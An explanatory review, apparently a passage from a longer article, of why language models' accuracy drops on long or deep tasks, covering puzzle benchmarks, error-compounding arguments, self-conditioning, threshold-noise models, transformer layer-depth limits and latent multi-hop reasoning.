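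The position of that first mistake is also evidence against a constant error rate. At a constant rate, a model with a 50% chance of making a mistake within 45 moves should complete 31 moves without one about 62% of the time. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. The model seems to have made the same kind of move less reliably when it was part of a larger puzzle.

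The third objection changes how to interpret the result. Writing the Hanoi program may require little more than recall, since it is a textbook example. But if a model can write the program and then fails to carry it out, its problem is better described as one of execution than of reasoning. The experiment with supplied algorithms supports this interpretation for the Tower of Hanoi. It is less convincing for Checker Jumping, where the "algorithm" was a trial-and-error search that left the model with most of the work of finding a solution.

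Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep output length from affecting the Hanoi results, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached. Success still dropped at around 8 disks, so output limits are an unlikely cause. The drop is compatible with small errors adding up, because 8 disks take at least 255 moves, and a 50% chance of completing them all requires 99.7% accuracy on each. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns. The pair struggled from 4 disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

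The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where the earlier models' accuracy had collapsed. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to get everyone across.

The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles, as Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge. Models in their tests solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed at River Crossing puzzles that needed 11. They suspect that River Crossing is rare in training data, and add that an 11-move puzzle has far fewer possible solutions to search than a 255-move one. That comparison seems irrelevant, because a solver that knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi does not search.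 A narrower claim than the original still holds after the dispute: within a single puzzle, the reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable as the solution grew longer, even when they knew the method and had room to write out every move.

### Problems that are only tedious

Tests without these flaws found the same trend. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) accepted some of the criticisms of the puzzle study and looked for problems that get longer without getting harder. In one task, the model gets a logical formula and four ways of assigning "true" and "false" to its variables (letters or names), and must pick the one that makes the formula true. The formula's depth is the length of its longest chain of nested operations. These are the scores for formulas with up to eight different variables, where guessing would give 25%.

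| Depth of formula | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 8 | 45% | 28% | 78% | 80% |
| 12 | 35% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

The two reasoning models, R1 and o1, still performed well at depth 8, where the other two were not far above guessing. At depth 12, all four were close to guessing. Deeper formulas also tend to contain more parts, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to width.

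Factors other than depth also affected accuracy. In a related task, o1 had to pick out the negation of a formula of depth 12. It scored 75% when the formula used single letters and 62% when it used random 20-character strings, though the logic was the same. Malek and colleagues list several causes of failure besides accumulated errors, including losing track of changing quantities, copying incorrectly, and guessing instead of calculating.

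Sun and colleagues tested four reasoning models on their OMEGA problems, and scores fell from near-perfect to near zero as complexity rose. They then examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to one type of problem, finding the rank of a matrix, which a standard procedure solves. Calculation accounted for about 65% of the model's written reasoning on the easiest level but under 40% on level 7, with guesses about the answer making up the difference. The remaining calculations were more accurate on the harder levels, so arithmetic slips cannot be the main reason for the lower scores.

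More attempts did not help on the hardest problems either. On one family of counting problems, 32 attempts brought scores close to 100% at low complexity but left them at zero on level 6. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts, so the models' success rate on the level-6 problems must have been close to zero, which occasional bad luck can't explain. An efficient method for the level-6 example needs to keep track of only 36 distinct situations, so the solution would easily have fitted in the model's output.

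Longer reasoning can let a model correct its mistakes, but it also gives the model chances to abandon a correct answer. In roughly 38% of R1's wrong answers on the easiest level, the model had reached the right answer and then rejected it.

A broader test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that accuracy also falls with depth outside mathematics. They wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions that apply the same operation once, twice, and so on up to 30 times. As the number of repetitions rose, most of the ten reasoning models they tested generally produced more reasoning and became less accurate.

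Models can also fail when a problem is made easier. Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one, chameleons of three colours meet in pairs, and two that differ in colour both turn into the third. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. This is impossible with the original numbers, but in the edited version two colours have equal numbers, so those chameleons can pair off. GPT-4o solved 75% of the originals and 20% of the easy versions, while o3, a stronger reasoning model, solved 88% and 74%. Every model did better when the easy puzzle was retold in a different setting, which suggests that the familiar wording had triggered the familiar solution. This is similar to the matching that Dziri and colleagues proposed, although here the problems had become less deep.

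### Which collapses have gone, and what late-2026 models do

Some of these failures disappeared quickly. Models from early 2025 failed at three-pair River Crossing, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it with little trouble a few months later. The failures on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three were never real ones. More often, accuracy still fell, but at a greater depth. In the logic task, reasoning models moved the drop from about depth 8 to depth 12. In another of Malek and colleagues' tasks, o1 could count six different words in a paragraph of at least 150 words almost without fail, but its accuracy fell below 40% on texts of 2,000 words or more. Written reasoning had also let models handle much greater depth in Sinha and colleagues' lookup-and-add task.

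None of these experiments includes a model from late 2026, so they don't show whether newer models' accuracy on multiplication, the Tower of Hanoi and the hardest OMEGA problems no longer collapses or collapses only on deeper problems.

A newer test, *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), does vary the number of stages for current models, but on a very different kind of task. Models wrote programs that build working machines in a 3D simulation. In the simplest task, the model reproduces a single mechanism from a picture. In the next, it builds a chain reaction of 4 to 13 stages, in which, for example, a ball rolls down a ramp, knocks over dominoes and tips a seesaw. In another, it gets only a list of parts and has to arrange them into a chain. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored each machine from 0 to 10.

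| Model | Single mechanism | Chain copied from images | Chain built from a list of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra in a coding agent | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in a coding agent | 5.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

The first column rates movement, while the other two rate each stage and how well it sets off the next, so only the last two are directly comparable. (The scores for the models on their own also include help, because GPT-6 Astra first repaired programs that would not run.)

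Scores fell as the chains grew longer. On the copying task, Fable 5.1 on its own dropped sharply at around 5 stages. GPT-6 Astra on its own and Fable 5.1 in a coding agent declined more gradually, and at 13 stages their scores were roughly a fifth of their scores on short chains. GPT-6 Astra in a coding agent declined the least. When GPT-6 Astra worked on its own from a list of parts, its score fell steeply between 5 and 8 stages, to below 1 out of 10.

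The scoring makes this decline more striking than a falling pass rate would be. A pass rate drops automatically when more stages have to succeed, but Peng and colleagues average the score over the stages, and that average need not drop. It will drop if one broken stage stops everything after it. Even then, if stages broke at a constant rate, a 13-stage machine would earn at least as many total points as a 4-stage one, so its average would be at least 4/13, or 31%, of the shorter machine's. The fall to about 20% of the shorter machine's average suggests that the individual stages were also worse in longer machines. However, the test seems to include only about ten machines of each length, so the difference between 20% and 31% could be noise.

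The gap between the two GPT-6 Astra results is harder to explain as noise. The model scored more than twice as high on the copied chains, and its accuracy fell much less as the chains got longer, when it worked inside a coding agent, where it could run and revise its program.

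## Does a small chance of error at every step explain the fall?

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the *p*ⁿ formula to argue against the basic design of language models. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they build on their own output one token at a time. LeCun pictured the correct answers to a question as a tree that branches wherever a correct answer could continue in more than one way. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the tree, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun adds that training can shrink *e* but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are just as fluent but not autoregressive. Sinha and colleagues cite a LeCun slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

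The formula implies that a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens and is right half the time has an *e* of about 1 in 29,000. Either such models make errors that rarely, or the formula leaves something out.

### What the argument assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions the three assumptions it shares with *p*ⁿ: a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair. LeCun has stated the independence assumption openly, in slides from a New York University seminar that give the formula "assuming independence of errors" (quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

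Accuracy can fall exponentially with length even if errors aren't independent. If the per-step error rate *e* is the chance that a token is wrong given that all earlier ones were right, the probability that all *n* tokens are right is exactly the product of the *n* success rates, however the errors depend on one another. This product shrinks exponentially if the error rate never drops below some fixed level. If the rate at token *t* were 0.01/*t*², for example, an answer of any length would be correct at least 98% of the time. Real error rates probably don't fall that fast, but they could fall somewhat if an answer's hard decisions come early and the rest is routine.

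The assumption about repair is the most disputed. It holds by definition in LeCun's picture, because no correct answer lies outside the tree. But an answer with a mistake the model could still correct is still inside the tree, so *e* must be lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes, perhaps much lower. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The chance of error can therefore fall as well as rise as the text gets longer. It may also rise faster than LeCun's formula allows. For example, if a model annotating a chess game wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, it may go on to describe a game that never took place.

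### A bound that allows for recovery

Dziri and colleagues proved a version of the argument that includes recovery. Their Proposition 4.2 covers depth, where a solver applies the same operation again and again to its own output. Let *s*ₙ be the probability that the value is correct after *n* steps. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is correct, and let *c* be the highest chance that a step produces the correct value from a wrong input. Then:

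```
sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)·sₙ₋₁ + c·(1 − sₙ₋₁)
   = (1 − ε − c)·sₙ₋₁ + c
```

The first term is the chance that the value was correct and stayed correct. The second is the chance that it was wrong and became correct. The two effects balance when *s* = *c*/(*c* + ε), and each step shrinks the distance from that level by a factor of 1 − ε − *c*. Since *s*₁ = 1 − ε, repeating the step gives:

```
sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − ε − c/(c + ε))
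```

With *c* = 0 this is the *p*ⁿ formula again. The table shows the highest possible success rate when ε is 0.01.

| Recovery chance *c* | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

(The paper's main text contains two slips. It describes the probability of failure as decreasing exponentially, when it means success, and its formula omits a *c*/(*c* + ε) term that the appendix includes.)

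Whether long chains must fail therefore depends on how *c* compares with ε. Dziri and colleagues argue that *c* is much smaller, because a wrong input leads to the right output only by coincidence. That is reasonable for the process in their proposition, in which each step uses only the previous value. A language model has more information, since its input still contains the question and all of its working. If it finds and repairs one mistake in ten at each step, the bound never falls below 91%. The proposition also applies to any solver that is accurate but imperfect, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not identify a weakness specific to transformers.

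Proposition 4.1 covers width, where a solver applies an operation *n* times to separate inputs and then combines the results. In long multiplication, for instance, it multiplies one number by each digit of the other and adds up the products. The success rate is below (1 − ε)ⁿ + *c*·(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ), where *c* is here an upper limit on the chance that wrong products still add up to the right total. With ε and *c* both at 0.01, this bound is 37% for 100 products, and as *n* grows it falls towards 1%, compared with 50% for a chain. The bound is lower because errors can cancel out only at the end, whereas in a chain they can do so at every step.

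This result does need independent errors. The paper concludes from it that a model that gets even one multiplication by a single digit wrong will almost certainly fail once the second number is long enough. But all the products in one problem share the first number, so a model that gets only 37 × 4 wrong can still multiply 12 by a number of any length.

### When the context already contains mistakes

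In Sinha and colleagues' lookup-and-add task, models have the plan and knowledge they need but become less accurate over successive turns. The growing context might be harder to process, or the model's own earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes were not counted again.

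Even when every earlier answer was correct, models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 because the context was longer. This drop was smaller in larger models, and three with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But as the share of earlier answers that were wrong rose, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a list full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

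Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not show self-conditioning. They were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task instead of continuing a text plausibly. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context, so the model works out each answer afresh. The second explanation has some support, because the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers and deleting the history also helped models that did not reason. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove self-conditioning, and telling models to check their answers did not fully remove it.

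Among reasoning models, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000 steps.

But self-conditioning cannot explain why flawless runs are so rare, because before the first mistake, the context contains no errors for the model to copy. Something else must have raised Qwen3-32B's error rate between its near-perfect first turn and its first mistake. After that mistake, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely and recovery less likely.

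A follow-up experiment shows that the error rate can rise for one part of a task but not another. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding. In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, but the rate for spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

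Much of that rise came from the task getting harder rather than the model getting worse. Codes that repeated after 150 or 300 records could only occur late in a run, and these were the ones the model tended to miss. It was no worse late in the run at spotting codes that repeated after 5 or 40 records. False alarms did increase, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse with the new ones. A rising error rate can mean that later steps are harder, even when they look the same as earlier ones.

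Serval also tested recovery by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. Without the reminder, *c* was close to zero for this part of the task. These errors propagated from the altered count, unlike the new errors that self-conditioning produces.

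### Random slips and systematic mistakes

A smooth decline in average accuracy does not show that errors are random. Suppose a model always answers 54 for 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 but makes no other mistakes. Those two products are 2% of all ordered pairs of digits, so the model gets a calculation with 35 random products right about half the time. A model that erred at random on 2% of products would have the same average accuracy. The difference appears only when the models repeat a problem they got wrong, because a random error will probably not recur, while the error on 7 × 8 will recur every time.

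Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for systematic mistakes inside a network. They trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial grade-school math problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. They kept the arithmetic easy by doing it modulo 23. The model solved 99% of new problems like those in training and many that needed more steps.

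The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the answer depended on a given quantity. Another predicted whether a quantity was both needed and ready to compute next. Both were right in the great majority of cases, and the second probe's overall error rate was about 1–2%. But in 40–60% of the cases where the model's first mistake was to compute a quantity too early or unnecessarily, the second probe had wrongly classified that quantity as needed and ready. Letting the model compare four candidate continuations as it wrote hardly changed this pattern, which suggests that many of the mistakes did not come from an unlucky choice of token.

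Ye and colleagues report that some mistakes were detectable before the model wrote its first step. This finding covers only unnecessary steps in otherwise correct solutions. In 51–83% of these cases, depending on the test, the first probe had already marked the unneeded quantity as necessary. The model was small and its problems were artificial, so these shares may not hold for commercial models.

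Larger models' mistakes also follow a clear pattern. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked over a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a row of "a"s separated by commas. Models counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly, often jumping to a round number such as 500 or 1,000 that was far from the correct count. Gemma 3 27B, for example, first failed at 27 symbols, after which it repeatedly answered 60 and later 100. If a model instead had a 1% chance of missing each symbol, it would count 1,000 symbols as roughly 990, and its error would grow gradually with the length of the row.

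Inside Gemma, a signal that had tracked the count lost its regular pattern at the same point. Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a limited set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and guess when these run out. Reasoning versions of the same models wrote several times as much text but did little better or even worse. The experiment is only indirect evidence about long chains, because a model can process the whole row without writing any intermediate counts. But it does show that a model can count almost perfectly at one length and resort to guessing at a slightly greater one.

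### A fall steeper than exponential

The same kind of drop appears when models have to write out every step. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools on three repetitive tasks. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. A constant error rate per step did not fit any of the 19 curves, each of which covered one model on one task. Accuracy stayed high and then dropped faster than an exponential, at lengths that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

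The researchers fitted the curves with a formula in which the error rate grows by a fixed percentage, between 0.3% and 10%, for each step added to the task. Three other formulas with two adjustable numbers fitted about as well, and one of them fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves. Hou and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that errors at different steps influence one another. Every step may also become harder as the whole task gets longer, and we can't tell from the curves which explanation is right. The effect doesn't require depth, since it also occurs in the letter task, where no step uses the result of another.

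Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a physical explanation for such a drop. In a transformer, *attention* sets how much weight each earlier token gets. When the transformer adds two long numbers, only two digits and a carry matter at each step, so all other tokens should get no weight. In their account, irrelevant tokens get a little weight anyway, and the resulting noise grows with the length of the task. Small amounts of noise don't change the output, because the network outputs whichever token is closest to its internal result, much as 6.9 and 7.1 both round to 7. Once the noise crosses a threshold, a different token is closer and the output is wrong.

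To turn this into a formula, they treat the largest deviation during a run as an arrow with *q* components, where *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the output could plausibly go wrong. Each component follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²*c*². In this model *c* is no longer a recovery chance but the length of the task, such as the number of digits to add. The answer is correct if the arrow is shorter than a threshold τ. With *r* = *q*σ²/τ² as a measure of the noise, the accuracy *a* is:

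```
a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to y,
and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity
```

If the small errors point in the same direction, doubling their number doubles the total error, so the variance grows with *c*². If they are independent, they partly cancel and the variance grows only with *c*. The general formula therefore uses *c*^(2α), with α = 1 for errors that add up and α = ½ for independent ones. Raju and Netrapalli found that both values fit about equally well, and chose α = 1 because it gives smaller values of *q*, which are easier to interpret.

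They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, a chain of multiplications and additions, the dynamic programming problem from *Faith and Fate*, the Tower of Hanoi, binary addition, multiplication, and decimal addition with and without a prescribed method. The formula fitted most of the curves well, while a constant error rate did not fit.

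For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included a rule that gives each move directly. Accuracy still collapsed, which supports the view that the earlier puzzle results came more from trouble with execution than from trouble with reasoning. The fitted values of *r* and *q* imply that the chance of an error-free list falls to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 for Flash and 37 for R1.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary decimal addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths, and when they told it to use one method, its results followed the curve. But the fitted *q* was then 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions. The formula also overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists in the reversal task.

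A good fit is limited evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers chose *r* and *q* separately for each model and task and did not measure the noise inside a network. In a slightly more direct test, they had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place in the number and should make the relevant digits easier to pick out. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the steps of the calculation, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

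### Why a short test can look perfect

When *q* = 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), which illustrates what a threshold means for testing. The table uses *r* = 0.0001 and compares the resulting accuracy with that of a constant error rate chosen to match it at length 100.

| Length of task | Noise with a threshold | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 30 | 99.998% | 87% |
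| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

In the threshold model, accuracy stays almost perfect for longer and then falls more steeply, but the decline slows again at great lengths. For large *c*, accuracy in this example is close to 1/(*rc*²), so doubling the length divides accuracy by four. In general, the formula makes accuracy fall as *c*^(−α*q*). The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2α*q*, which would mean dividing by sixteen here, but the derivation in its appendix agrees with −α*q*.

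Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks of length 30. With a constant error rate like the one in the table, about 26 would fail. With the threshold, the tester would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate at length 30 is below 1.5%. Assuming a constant error rate per step, the tester would then predict at least 95% success at length 100 and 90% at length 200. The actual success rates would be 63% and 22%.

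## How many steps can a network take without writing them down?

A model that answers immediately has no written mistakes to build on, but it also fails as problems get deeper. One possible reason is its limited number of layers. Information in a forward pass moves only from each layer to the next, so a network with 80 layers can do at most 80 rounds of dependent computation, and one step of a problem may take several. This limit is separate from the random errors that build up in long written reasoning, and would stop even a network that made no such errors.

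### Looking up a value that has not arrived yet

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, analyse the smallest case, two steps in one attention layer. A prompt lists *n* people with their mothers and *n* people with their professions, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother, Helen. The position that holds the question collects a weighted average from all the other positions. John's name is in the question, so attention can find the sentence about him, but it cannot also find Helen's profession, because her name only reaches that position in the same layer.

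The proof replaces the layer with three people. Faye knows every profession, Grace knows every mother, and Xavier has to answer the question using one message from each. Faye does not know whose profession matters, so the message has to describe the whole list, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. An attention layer has less room. Each of its *H* heads (attention calculations that run side by side) passes on *d* numbers and a total weight, at *p* bits each. If the list needs more bits than that, some different lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell them apart:

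```
R = n·log₂ n − H(d + 1)p
If R > 0, the chance of a wrong answer is at least R / (3n·log₂ n)
```

The result needs no unproved assumption, but it is weak in practice. A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 198,144 bits, enough for lists of about 14,000 people. With 20,000 people, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 10%, and the formula never gives a minimum above a third. A second layer removes the obstacle, because the question's position already has Helen's name by then.

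### More layers, more steps

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a similar limit for any fixed number of layers. The task is a chain of *L* lookups in tables that appear in the reverse of the order in which they are needed. Most of the lookups also need a piece of the question, which comes at the end of the prompt. Tokens in a language model can only draw on earlier tokens, so the network cannot combine the tables in advance. A small network with *L* + 1 layers can solve the task, but one with *L* layers cannot if the prompt is long enough.

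The theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. It requires *Hdp* to be at most *n* raised to the power 2^(−4*L*), and for two layers that exponent is 1/256. With layers the size of the one above, the prompt would need about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. The theorem shows that one extra layer can matter enormously, but it doesn't show where any real model's limit lies.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys which problems a network with a fixed number of layers can solve at every input length. If the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority votes.

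Tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph are simple tasks, but both probably lie outside TC⁰. Peng and colleagues add evaluating arbitrary circuits to this list, and argue that such limits largely explain the failures in *Faith and Fate*. That claim seems too strong for multiplication, which is in TC⁰. They also note that their limits apply only when a task's depth exceeds the logarithm of the prompt length.

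In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how many layers the two tasks need. A network can combine *n* shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers in their construction. For paths among *n* points, it can find every connection of up to two links, then four, then eight, and so on, which takes 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers.

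| Layers | Longest series of shuffles | Largest graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 points |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 2.1 billion points |

The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 shuffles because it leaves out the rounding. The figures in the graph column are harder to reach than they look, because the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2 million tokens for 128 points.

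Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks to track shuffles, because a construction shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. The number of shuffles a network could track with 95% accuracy doubled with every 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the construction, and reached about 310 at 24 layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven shuffles.

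### What is proved and what is conjecture

Some of these limits hold only if certain classes of problems really are different. Complexity theorists generally believe that they are.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One attention layer fails at two-step lookups in long enough lists | Proved |
| *L* layers fail at *L* reversed lookups in long enough prompts | Proved |
| A fixed number of layers cannot go beyond TC⁰ | Proved |
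| A fixed number of layers cannot track shuffles of any length | True if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| A fixed number of layers cannot find paths in directed graphs of any size | True if L ≠ NL |
| A fixed number of layers cannot evaluate circuits of any size | True if L ≠ P |

NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the circuits' depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at that same rate, and NL contains those it could solve with the same memory if it always guessed correctly. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

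In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta described whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. A proof of any of the three conjectures would have answered it, so none had been proved by then. The major results of that autumn concern other questions and do not separate the classes in the table. OpenAI released a manuscript, one of many that appear in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), arguing that random choices add nothing to what a computer can do with very little memory. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, is about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Whether P equals NP was still open in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), but the limits on transformers do not depend on it.

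### One question, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked inside language models as they completed sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer combines two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it at every layer. When the model succeeds, the computation looks roughly like this:

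```
                 at "Imagine"                at "is"
early layers     performer → John Lennon
middle layers    John Lennon  ------------>  spouse of John Lennon
late layers                                  Yoko Ono
```

In the early layers, the numbers at "Imagine" come to represent Lennon, although his name does not appear in the text. Attention then carries this information to the last word, where later layers retrieve his spouse.

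This order can cause a failure even when the network has stored both facts. Each layer has its own weights, so if the network stores the fact about Lennon's marriage only in its early layers, the second step comes too late to use it. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying the internal activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the network could attempt the second step again. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the right answer. They tried many pairs of layers, so some of these successes may be luck.

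In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had also found that the second step was weaker. The evidence for the first step grew clearly stronger as models got larger, but the evidence for the second did not.

### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of such failures, the *compositionality gap*. Among two-step questions whose parts a model can answer separately, the gap is the share that the model still gets wrong. It stayed at about 40% across the sizes of GPT-3. Larger models answered more of the single-step questions correctly but were no better at combining the answers. The gap narrowed when the models wrote out the intermediate steps.

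A correct answer does not prove that a model joined two facts, because the start and end of the chain may have appeared together in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore removed questions where this was likely. On questions whose parts they could answer separately, the best models were right about 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" An overall accuracy figure therefore hides large differences between kinds of facts.

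In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on invented facts so that they controlled all the information it received. Long after it had fitted its training data, the network began to answer new two-step questions almost perfectly, but only if the facts involved had also appeared in other two-step questions during training. It never learned to combine facts that had appeared only on their own.

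The researchers found that this happened because the second step took place in the upper layers, where the network needed a copy of the second fact. If that fact had only appeared alone in training, the network had never been rewarded for making the copy. Results on these facts improved when the researchers made the layers share weights, which gave every layer access to the same facts.

Large models have the same weakness with newly learned facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine two of these facts when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, they did no better than chance if the facts came from separate documents, but they could succeed if one was a real fact they already knew. Real facts appear in many contexts during training, so a model may store them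 in more layers, although the experiment did not test this.

### Two, three and four steps in recent models

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested newer models on chains of real facts. A two-step question might ask which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps. Always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5%.

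| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. If the fourth step had removed the same proportion of Gemini's successes as the third did, Gemini would still have scored about 19%. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt instead counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong, which leaves a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

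The effect of one more step is clearest in a related test. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, in 85.7% of questions. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy was 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. Naming an element from its atomic number is easy by itself, so the difficulty probably comes from doing it after the addition.

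When Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and over 75% of the four-step ones. The failures on recalled facts therefore don't mean that the models have too few layers for four steps. Chaining facts recalled from the weights seems to be much harder than chaining facts looked up in the prompt.

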